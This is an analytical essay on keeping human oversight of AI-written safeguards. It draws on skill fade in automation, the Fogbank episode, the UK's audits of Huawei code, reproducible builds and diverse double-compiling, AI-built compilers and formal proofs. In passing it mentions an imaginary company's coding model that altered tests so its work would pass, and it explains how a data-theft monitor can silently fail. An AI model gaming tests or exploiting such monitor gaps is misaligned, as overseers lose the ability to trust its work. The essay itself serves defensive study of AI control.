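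They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work is under way. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The tools do differ in this way, which is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but only a study over time could settle whether people will adapt.

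### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who supervise agents regularly do the underlying task without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, calls for institutions to require such practice so that it does not depend on individuals' good intentions. The practice could take a modest amount of time, such as one working day a month, which is about 5 per cent of an engineer's time.

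None of the pilot, colonoscopy or developer studies tested whether regular unaided practice keeps people able to check a machine's work. The best indirect evidence comes from aviation, where regulators limit how long a pilot can go without flying, based on research into how quickly each skill fades. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots without passengers may go almost two years without flying if they fly by sight, but only six months if they fly by instruments, which takes more thinking. An AI developer would need to measure how quickly its own auditors' skills fade before it could say whether one day of unaided practice a month was enough.

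What people practise matters as well as how often. The pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others when the researchers falsified the instruments. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. Similarly, engineers who rebuild the same monitor by hand every year might get very good at building it but no better at finding new kinds of fault. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't rehearse a fault nobody has thought of, but they can practise general ways of tracking down a problem from what they do know.

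An auditor could get this practice from planted faults of kinds she has not seen before. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in agents' work to see whether supervisors catch them, and giving a supervisor who misses them a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators with computer help did worse than those without, because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Supervisors are less likely to lose trust in the system if they learn afterwards which errors were planted, so that they don't blame the system for them. A company could also plant faults only in separate exercises.

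People who are asked to work without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were told not to use AI did so. In the second, after clearer warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. The pilot participants were strangers doing paid tasks online, and engineers who understand the purpose of an exercise may be more willing to follow its rules. But a company that counts hours of unaided practice would still need some way to check that nobody had used AI.

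Ordinary work can provide some practice too. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that an auditor write down her verdict before she sees the model's, which lets her judge independently of it and gives her practice. Casner and colleagues hoped that pilots could likewise maintain their skills by actively following what the automation does, but they doubted whether people can keep this up with a system that seldom fails.

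Even an engineer in perfect practice can't follow a machine that weighs more factors than she can, and does so faster. Bainbridge proposed that the computer make decisions using methods and a pace the operator can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. A company likewise gives up some efficiency to make decisions easier to follow when it replaces a monitor's forty partial scores with ten plain rules. Bainbridge also expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

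## Fogbank, a material its makers forgot how to produce

An organisation can lose a skill when the people who have it leave, even if nobody forgets anything. This happened with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads, needed new Fogbank in the 2000s and struggled to make it.

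The main public source is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The staff who made Fogbank in the 1980s kept few records of the process. The production plant closed in the 1990s and workers later dismantled it, leaving only a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the ageing W76 warheads in 2000, almost everyone with expertise in making Fogbank had retired or left.

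NNSA listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to have two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant, at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, started about a year late. NNSA used the pilot plant until 2003, then moved its funding to other warheads and didn't pay for more work there until 2004. It dropped the substitute material early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests, and computer models were not yet good enough to show that a substitute would behave the same way. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA's own staff had cautioned against reasoning that "we did it before so we can do it again".

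In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It began an effort called "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for its laboratories and plants, but still completed the first warhead a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. The total was about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the whole programme to cost.

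### The impurity

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, published a technical account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The new team had run into production failures much like those the original scientists had noted, and it traced them to an impurity. The original purification process had left some of this impurity in the material, which slightly changed its structure, and a later step depended on that change. The first makers did not know this, so they never wrote it down, tested for it or controlled it. The new plant purified its ingredients more thoroughly, which made the final product worse.

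Once they understood what the impurity did, the team worked out how much of it the material needed, added that amount in a separate step and monitored it. They therefore understood Fogbank better than its original makers had.

The people who retired took useful experience with them, but they could not have warned anyone about the impurity, so "forgot" is not quite the right word. Better records might have let the new team repeat the old purification exactly, with the same equipment and ingredients, but the team would still have had no reason to expect purer ingredients to do harm.

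### Whether NNSA had lost the recipe

NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In an August 2009 statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had to recreate a production capability from nothing, which is always difficult with a complex material, and that retirements made the job harder. It said it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, about a year after it found the bad batches, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. NNSA based this last claim on the material meeting its design requirements. Nobody could confirm it by exploding a warhead, because the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992.

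NNSA and GAO may disagree less than they appear to. A list of production steps could well have survived. But following the steps in a new plant did not produce usable Fogbank in 2007, and the team had to find out why the steps had once worked. NNSA had a reputation to protect, but Los Alamos, one of its own laboratories, conceded in the title of its article that knowledge was lost.

Others put more of the blame on management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the GAO report as evidence of poor planning and incompetence. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes from the Los Alamos article that Fogbank production had needed only some emphasis to recover. Both groups were taking part in a political dispute in which supporters of new warheads had cited Fogbank as evidence that the country could not maintain its old ones indefinitely.

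GAO's findings give the critics some support, because the new plant's late start matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. With another year of trial runs, the engineers might have found the impurity before the deadline. Under better management they would still have had to discover it, though they would have done so sooner.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

Five years before NNSA listed Fogbank as a risk, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could lose the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is knowledge people can put into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge nobody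 has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone can't pass it on. For example, a baker who can tell by touch when dough is ready has tacit knowledge, and an apprentice learns it by handling dough beside her.

MacKenzie and Spinardi based their argument on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. They wrote in The Independent that physicists on the Manhattan Project first expected the hard part of building an atomic bomb to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

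MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and the designers trained no successors, people would have "uninvented" nuclear weapons in an important though qualified sense. Someone could still build them again, but would have to reinvent part of the work rather than simply copy it. A ban on testing could have some of the same effect, because designers would have to rely more on explicit knowledge and would have less reason to be confident in their weapons.

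The main objection is that capable newcomers can work the knowledge out for themselves. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, a secret 1960s project at the Livermore laboratory in California. The laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them access only to unclassified information and asked for a credible weapon design, which they produced. If three beginners could do that, the experts' unwritten knowledge seems much less important.

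The experiment is good evidence that people can replace a lot of tacit knowledge by reasoning from published science. But the three physicists had to produce only a design, whereas NNSA already had a working warhead design and struggled to make one of the materials. The experiment therefore limits MacKenzie and Spinardi's claims about design more than their claims about manufacture. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives tacit knowledge a smaller role, treating its erosion as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the loss of the materials, skills and institutions that a weapons programme needs.

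Fogbank is also an imperfect example of tacit knowledge. The baker knows something she can't put into words, whereas nobody knew about the impurity. The old process happened to include it, and kept working as long as people repeated it the same way. In both cases, though, a successor who has only the written instructions lacks something essential and can't tell from them what it is.

The weapons laboratories were already writing down their knowledge 12 years before the bad batches of Fogbank. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on their Knowledge Preservation Project, an archive of scientific and engineering know-how. Scientists at Los Alamos feared that without it the country might be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years. Even a complete archive could not have included the impurity, because contributors can record only what they know. In 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory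 still described preserving knowledge as important, but it also described new ways of training people.

### How the gap came to light

The W76 warheads remained in service during the years when nobody could have made more Fogbank, and they did not change when the last expert retired. Similarly, the fact that a monitor works today does not show whether its owners could replace it. NNSA knew in general terms that it had lost expertise, but it did not know which piece of knowledge would matter, and it was confident enough to shelve the substitute. The engineers discovered the specific gap only when they made Fogbank and it was bad.

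Small-scale practice gave some earlier warning. NNSA learned from the additional work at the pilot plant that certain techniques greatly affected quality, and it adjusted them. GAO concluded that NNSA missed chances to learn more because it did less of this work than it had planned. A small plant costs money to run every year and produces nothing that anyone urgently needs, so it is easy to cut.

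### Keeping a copy and being able to rebuild

The comparison with AI-built safeguards fails in one important way, because people can copy software exactly and with almost no effort. If the engineers at Y-12 could have copied the old plant exactly, including its imperfect purification, they would have made good Fogbank without ever learning about the impurity. A company that stores a monitor's code and the programs it depends on can reproduce the monitor without understanding why it works. AI can also document every revision with little effort, whereas the makers of Fogbank left few records.

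Experiments are also much easier to run in software. To test an idea about Fogbank, engineers had to make another batch. An engineer who wants to know which of the monitor's forty partial scores matter can switch off each one in turn and rerun the 1,000 test records. She could also test all 780 pairs, probably within a day. A search like the one for the impurity might take her only hours.

But people can copy the monitor without knowing why it works, and then they can't predict which changes to the systems around it will break it. Suppose the program that records agents' actions writes one line for every piece of a large file transfer, and the monitor has learned to treat a burst of such lines as a sign of theft. An engineer then changes the program to write one line per transfer. The monitor is still an exact copy of one that worked, but it now misses large thefts because it depended on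 the extra lines, as Fogbank depended on the impurity. It will still pass its tests if nobody updates the test records to the new format.

Her experiments with the partial scores have a similar limit. If one of the forty scores catches only a kind of theft that is missing from the test records, switching it off won't change the results, and she may delete it as useless. The Fogbank team at least knew from its tests that the batches were bad, so it knew to look for a cause.

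If the model that wrote the monitor turns out to be faulty, a stored copy of the monitor is no help, because the copy is in doubt too. To replace the monitor, the company needs a record of what it was meant to catch.

Documentation written by AI could supply this, but only to the extent that the AI has the information. A model that adjusted forty weights until the test results improved has evidence that the adjustments helped, but may have none about why. If an engineer asks for reasons, it can still produce plausible ones. Even if the first makers of Fogbank had kept careful records, they would probably have written that the purification step was meant to remove impurities. That explanation would have been true, but it would have encouraged their successors to remove more of them.

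In another respect, a company that relies on AI is worse off than NNSA was. Fogbank production had stopped, so NNSA knew it would have to restart production and could plan for that. AI systems keep building and repairing monitors, so the company may not find out whether its engineers could do the work themselves until it loses access to the model or stops trusting it.

The company could create such an occasion by giving two engineers the monitor's documentation, but not its code, and asking them to build a replacement. They could then compare their version with the stored copy. Some disagreements between the two monitors would come from the engineers' own mistakes, and others would show what the documentation had left out. Investigating them would take time, which an emergency might not allow. NNSA had planned two years for relearning how to make Fogbank, but its new plant started late, leaving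 only one.

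## Huawei's telecoms equipment and the problem of software built by someone else

NNSA had to recover a process that its own plants had once run, whereas British phone companies that bought network equipment from the Chinese supplier Huawei depended on software that neither they nor their government had written. Britain arranged for security-cleared staff to read Huawei's code, and the yearly public reports on their work show how much outsiders can learn about a large software system.

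The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, but its staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, took the lead in appointing HCSEC's senior managers and had the final say over which products it examined. From 2014, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported on the centre's work. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the phone companies. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

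### What the examiners could see

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. The process of producing that file is called a build. HCSEC's examiners had Huawei's source code, its equipment and working copies of the phone companies' networks. In 2018, HCSEC had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems.

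The examiners had much more trouble showing that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. Their first attempt, in 2011, failed. The board explained in its *Annual Report 2020* that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the source code for features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the examiners had spent about six years reading an incomplete version.

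Even with the full code, the evaluators could not reproduce the binaries. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* traced this to Huawei's own engineering. Huawei's developers could not reliably get the same result when they built the same product twice, and an analysis of four products from different product groups found this problem in all of them.

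The board's *Annual Report 2019* gives the reasons. The machines Huawei used for builds still held source code and other leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools could turn the same source into different binaries, or changed their output according to settings on the machine. Components with the same version number differed significantly. If a build picks up a leftover file, for example, the binary will contain code that is missing from the package the examiners read, even if nobody tried to hide it.

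The NCSC had demanded better record-keeping of code and tools in 2010. HCSEC described many of the remaining defects in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. By mid-2018, one of the four products had a repeatable build, but no British phone company could install that version because it depended on software their networks lacked. The board came to doubt that matching binaries one product at a time was worth the effort unless Huawei redesigned its build process from scratch.

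By the end of 2019, the examiners had matched the source to the binary for eight builds. This gave them good evidence that the code they had inspected was the code in use. But Huawei had achieved the matches through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that they would continue unless the company's ordinary process produced them.

### The state of the code

For one quality review, the examiners compared two major versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The newer version was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. They looked at how each version used OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use to encrypt network traffic. The older software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, covering four versions of the library, and 304 partial copies. Whenever someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and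 fix every affected copy.

The newer version had only six complete copies of OpenSSL and 17 partial ones, a large improvement, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. A manager who tracked only the number of copies could have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

The examiners also checked how the software copied data in memory. An unsafe copying function does not check that the data fits the space set aside for it, so an attacker who sends too much data may be able to overwrite neighbouring memory. Huawei's own coding rules, mandatory since 2013, banned such functions. On one circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, about 11 per cent of calls to memory-copying functions and 22 per cent of calls to text-copying functions were to unsafe versions.

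In some places, programmers had defined a function with "SAFE" in its name that just called the unsafe version. A search of the source code for prohibited names would have missed those calls. The examiners had counted calls in the binary, which keeps the unsafe function but not the misleading name. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it, and noted that this made a code auditor's job exceptionally hard. It also found that developers had wrongly suppressed warnings from automatic checking tools.

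Repairs could introduce new faults. In 2019, HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's broadband equipment, and Huawei fixed them within the agreed time. Its fix also added a command that switched off other layers of protection.

The NCSC attributed these defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused any of them. Any capable attacker can use the openings that poor engineering leaves. The imaginary company's honest coding model likewise left a gap in its monitor by accident.

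### Why the board gave only limited assurance

In its *Annual Report 2017*, the board concluded that HCSEC met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were sufficiently under control. A year later, the board said it could give only limited assurance. Its main reasons were the lack of a link between source code and binaries, and Huawei's reliance on third-party software whose long-term support would end while Huawei's products were still in use. In 2019, it also cited the poor quality of Huawei's code and the lack of a credible plan to improve it.

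The board's confidence fell as the examiners learned more, though the equipment had not necessarily become worse. In 2020, the board said that its continued limited assurance did not mean British networks were more vulnerable than the year before. It saw the discovery of so many problems as evidence that the arrangement was working, and explained that it could give even limited assurance only because the examiners understood the defects fairly well. A company that stopped auditing its safeguards would find fewer defects and might feel more confident, but that confidence would be much less justified.

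Huawei's teams worked in different ways, so the NCSC could not assume that what it had learned about one product held for another. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station software, and the examiners had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five came from one worldwide product line, but HCSEC had no evidence of this, so it could not rely on analysis done abroad. The examiners became more productive by writing better tools, and could not have covered such large products without them.

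Britain had people who could understand and test the software, but it depended on Huawei to maintain it. This mattered when the NCSC found that many products relied on an old operating system from another supplier, in which a flaw in one program could give an attacker control of everything running alongside it. Replacement work took 18 months to begin. By the end of 2020, according to the oversight board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei and the phone companies had dealt with about half of the affected circuit boards, another 23 per cent were no longer supported, and a quarter still needed work. In an emergency, the NCSC could tell Huawei what to repair, but the oversight board did not consider this a sustainable way to run a network.

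### Huawei's response and the government's decision

Computer Weekly reported that Huawei thanked the board for its 2018 findings and promised to address them. Huawei later pledged $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wrote to all employees in December 2018 to explain why. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei pointed out that the level of assurance had hardly changed since 2018 and that the NCSC did not blame the Chinese state for the defects. It added that its products had served 3 billion people over 30 years with above-average stability and reliability.

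A good reliability record is weak evidence that equipment is free of vulnerabilities, because a base station can carry calls perfectly for years while containing a flaw that nobody has yet exploited. The board welcomed the $2 billion pledge but described it as a budget for activities that Huawei had not specified. Two years after the pledge, the examiners still found no overall improvement in quality during 2020, although Huawei had fixed many individual problems and made progress on matching binaries to source code.

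These findings alone did not lead Britain to ban the equipment. In January 2020, after two years of limited assurance, the government decided to keep suppliers like Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks but let them provide up to 35 per cent of the part that connects to phones. In July, it announced in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* that phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It said it was doing this because new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chip technology it relied on. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer guarantee the security of products that Huawei would have to redesign around unfamiliar parts.

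A Huawei spokesman told Telecoms Tech News that the decision would push up bills and move Britain "into the digital slow lane". In October 2022, the government legally required 35 network operators to carry out the removal. Its *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* cited the board's reports from 2018 to 2021, the sanctions, the Chinese state's power to compel companies, and the danger of the country depending on one supplier. The government estimated that Huawei held 44 per cent of the market for full-fibre broadband networks in 2019.

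Removing the equipment also took longer than planned. The government delayed two interim deadlines because, as it explained in *Huawei legal notices issued*, a few operators could not have met them without risking network outages. We would expect this kind of difficulty if the argument that human control weakens over time is right.

### Proving which code is running

Engineers have several ways to solve the problem that occupied HCSEC for most of a decade. One is a reproducible build, which lets anyone with the same source code and tools produce the same binary, byte for byte. HCSEC aimed for a slightly weaker standard that allowed differences between the two binaries if Huawei could explain every one.

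To make a build reproducible, engineers record the exact source code and the exact version of every tool, then remove anything that varies from one build to the next. Many build programs, for instance, insert the current time into the binary or process files in whatever order the disk returns them, so engineers set a fixed time and sort the files. Several people then build the program on separate machines and compare short digital fingerprints of the results. If someone has tampered with one of the machines, the fingerprint of its build will almost certainly differ from the others.

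This comparison fails if everyone uses the same bad compiler, because the binaries will all match but be wrong. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler can behave in ways its source code does not reveal, so reading the source is not enough to establish that the compiler is trustworthy.

David Wheeler worked out a test for this, which he set out in full in his doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). It applies to a compiler that can compile its own source code, as many can. Call the suspect compiler A. The tester also needs a second compiler, B, from a different origin:

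1. Use A to compile A's source code, and check that the result is identical to A.
2. Use B to compile A's source code. Call the result C.
3. Use C to compile A's source code again.
4. Compare this last result with A.

C and A contain different machine instructions because B translates source code in its own way. But if A is a faithful translation of the source that C was also built from, the two should produce identical output from identical input, and the files compared in the last step should match exactly. If A does something its source does not describe, C will normally lack that behaviour and the files will differ.

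B can be slow, old or even contain unrelated malicious code. It only has to translate A's source correctly and not share A's hidden behaviour. Separately built monitors need the same kind of independence, but it is easier to arrange here because the tester can pick a compiler that another company wrote decades earlier. Wheeler used Intel's compiler to check a version of GCC, the free compiler used to build much of the world's software, and the two binaries matched. A mismatch is harder to interpret because ordinary bugs can also cause one, as Wheeler found in an early trial on a small compiler.

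Someone who distrusts every available compiler can instead rebuild the whole system from a seed, a starting program small enough for a person to check every byte by hand. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Nieuwenhuizen and Courtès, 2023) describes how the Guix project, which distributes free software, did this with a seed of 357 bytes. Written out in hexadecimal, the seed would fill less than half a page.

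The seed only turns typed digits into a binary. Guix uses it to build a slightly more convenient tool of the same kind, then an assembler, which lets programmers write instructions as short words. With the assembler, Guix builds a very simple compiler, then a better one, and eventually GCC and the rest of the system. People can read the source of each tool built along the way, and only tools from earlier steps compile it. Guix previously started from about 250 megabytes of ready-made binaries, which nobody could have checked by hand.

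Guix's chain still ran on an existing operating system, under the control of a prebuilt program of about 25 megabytes. None of these methods checks the computer's chips, but they leave an attacker far fewer places to hide something between the source code and the binary.

### What a matching binary does not show

The HCSEC Oversight Board said that linking source code to a binary does not assure the code's quality or security. A perfect build of the 4G base station would still have contained all ten OpenSSL vulnerabilities.

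In 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in most Linux systems. An attacker had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer, and had hidden the back door in the files that the project released. Anyone who rebuilt the program from those files would have produced the same back door, so comparing binaries would not have exposed it. Freund found it because he noticed that logging in to a computer was taking about half a second longer than usual, and was curious and skilled enough to trace the delay.

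The imaginary company could give its data-theft monitor a reproducible build in an afternoon. Ten engineers could each rebuild the monitor and get the same file, which would prove that nobody had secretly replaced it. But every copy would still accept work tickets that agents had opened themselves. The engineers could do all this without reading any of the code, and the company would still not know whether the monitor worked.

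Reproducible builds are still worth having, because without them an auditor may spend months studying the wrong code. They also let engineers rely on a colleague's careful audit after confirming that they are running exactly the version she audited. But when a model revises a safeguard every week, each new binary needs a new audit, or at least a careful reading of what changed.

In one respect, AI-written software is easier to audit than Huawei's. A company that lets a coding model change its own systems usually has all the source code, a record of every change and a modern build process. The harder part is finding out what the code does, which HCSEC's examiners still had to do after they had matched the eight binaries.

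### A compiler that nobody had checked

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described using 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the programming language C. After about two weeks and nearly $20,000 in computing costs, they had produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed about 99 per cent of a difficult set of tests that people had written for GCC, an existing compiler.

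Carlini worked mainly on the agents' environment. He chose and wrote tests, improved the feedback the agents received, and added checks when new features kept breaking old ones. He looked at the code closely enough to judge its quality reasonable but well below an expert's. But in a note published with the code, he advised people not to use the compiler because nobody had validated its correctness. He also wrote that he worried about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified.

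The tests were unusually good for a project that nobody reviewed line by line. C has a published standard, and programmers have spent decades collecting programs that expose compiler mistakes. Carlini also used GCC as an independent check. When the agents got stuck compiling Linux, he had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler compile a random selection. If the resulting system failed, the new compiler had probably made a mistake in one of its files, and the agents could narrow down which by giving more of them back to GCC.

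Even so, soon after the release users reported that on their machines the compiler could not build a program that only prints "Hello world", because it failed to find some standard files. The tests had passed on Carlini's setup, but they did not show whether the compiler would work on other machines. Users noticed this failure at once, but if a compiler mistranslated one rare combination of instructions, the error could go unnoticed for years, and an attacker who learned of it could write innocent-looking source code that exploits it.

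A safeguard would usually be harder to test than this compiler. Nobody has published a standard for what counts as data theft, and companies have no trusted older monitor, comparable to GCC, for finding a new monitor's mistakes. Carlini's results are therefore not good evidence that agents can build reliable monitors from tests alone, because most of what made his tests informative would be missing.

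The experiment also offers auditors some help. Wheeler's method needs a second compiler from a different origin, and writing one used to take specialists years. If agents can produce one for $20,000, testers could afford several and check a suspect compiler against each. Carlini's compiler would suit only part of this work, because it handles C while GCC's own source is now in C++, and it still relied on GCC for some of the code that starts up a PC. But a tester can learn something from a perfect match without understanding the second compiler, so in this case code that nobody has read can strengthen an independent check.

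### Half a million lines in 11 days

By July 2026, AI agents had also ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

People could not have read that much code carefully in 11 days. An engineer who reads 400 lines in two hours would need about 335 eight-hour days, even if the Rust version were no longer than the original. About 30 engineers would have had to do nothing else to finish in time. In a port of this size, people can review the rules for the translation, the riskiest passages and a sample of the rest. They have to rely on automatic checks for most of the lines, as Anthropic increasingly does for the code it merges into its own systems.

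A port is easier to check than new software because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript programs, so the same tests can run on both versions. Since people had developed the tests for the Zig version, they are a fairly independent check on the Rust version, unless the agents altered them to make them pass, as the imaginary company's model did.

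Rust's compiler is another check that does not depend on who wrote the code. It rejects many of the memory errors that HCSEC found in Huawei's base station. Programmers can bypass some of its checks by marking a passage "unsafe", and Bun has to do this where it calls its JavaScript engine, which is written in C++. Unlike Huawei's misleading function names, the mark shows reviewers where to look, so they could focus their limited time on those passages.

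Tests written for the old version cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. Users may rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down, such as the order in which Bun returns a list of files, much as Fogbank's makers relied on an impurity. Engineers could look for changes in such behaviour by running thousands of real programs on both versions and comparing the results. They could do this without understanding all of the new code, but they would need to know Bun well enough to tell a harmless difference from a serious one.

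The engineers who knew the Zig version have an advantage over newcomers. If the agents kept the original structure, with each Rust file matching a Zig file, much of the engineers' knowledge still applies. If the agents reorganised the program, the engineers have to learn it again, and they may feel little pressure to do so while agents can fix every bug. The old version will also become less useful for comparison as Bun gains features that exist only in Rust. Unless someone proves mathematically that those features are correct, the evidence that they work will come from new tests and from people who have read the new code.

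## Checking a result without understanding the machine that produced it

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 in a minute, whoever found it. Some computer scientists hope to check AI-built safeguards in a similar way. An AI would supply each safeguard with evidence that a small program can check, and people would need to understand only that program and the claim it checks. If this worked widely, people could rely on code that nobody had read, such as much of the Rust version of Bun.

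### A proof that a program can check

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise artificial language. Each statement is either an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a small program that verifies every step. Suppose engineers want to show that an AI agent's request will not let customer data out of their company:

1. The request has no approval. (assumption)
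2. If the request has no approval, the gateway refuses it. (assumption)
3. If the gateway refuses it, no customer data leaves. (assumption)
4. The gateway refuses it. (from 1 and 2)
5. No customer data leaves. (from 4 and 3)

The proof uses a single rule, which is that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P, then Q". To check line 4, the program confirms that the condition in line 2 matches line 1 and that the consequence in line 2 matches line 4. It checks line 5 the same way. If the proof cited lines 1 and 3 for line 5, the program would reject it, because line 1 is not the condition in line 3. The program only compares symbols, so it needs no information about what a gateway is, and it can check a proof of a million lines by the same method, though this takes longer.

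The proof checker also doesn't test whether the assumptions are true. If the agent can also hide data in error reports that bypass the gateway, line 3 is false, but the proof would still pass. Engineers who verify real software would prove line 2 from the gateway's code instead of assuming it, but some assumptions always remain for people to judge.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle include large programs that help people or AI systems find proofs, and a much smaller core that checks the finished proof. A mistake in the search programs may waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted if the core is sound.

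### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

The best-known program with a proof of this kind is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of a system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave only in ways allowed by its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do.

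The kernel's proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Few companies would put that much work into verifying a safeguard. AI could change this by writing the proofs, because a checker works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

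An auditor who relied on the proof would still have to read the specification, which was 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code. The team made about 300 changes to it during the proof, roughly half of them because of bugs. The team later proved some simpler properties from the specification, such as that a program can't alter data without permission. An auditor can understand a property like that much faster than the full specification.

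The 2009 proof also assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the boot code and about 600 lines of assembly code all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by comparing the compiled binary with the C code, but the hardware still had to be trusted. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks in which one program extracts another's secrets by measuring tiny differences in a processor's timing. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing, so they gave no assurance against Spectre even though every step was valid.

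AI systems now write proofs about ordinary software. Lean's June 2026 slides present a version of the compression library zlib that an AI converted into Lean and proved correct. The theorem on the slide is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit. A reader can understand this in a minute, but a program that never made a file smaller could satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover whether other software can open the compressed files. A short specification is easier to read than seL4's 4,900 lines, but it usually leaves more out.

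### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, the largest test so far of how people cope with AI-written proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

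A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported OpenAI's statement that its own audit had found the problems, but other coverage credited outside experts. A proof checker would reject a formal proof that depended on the wrong sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

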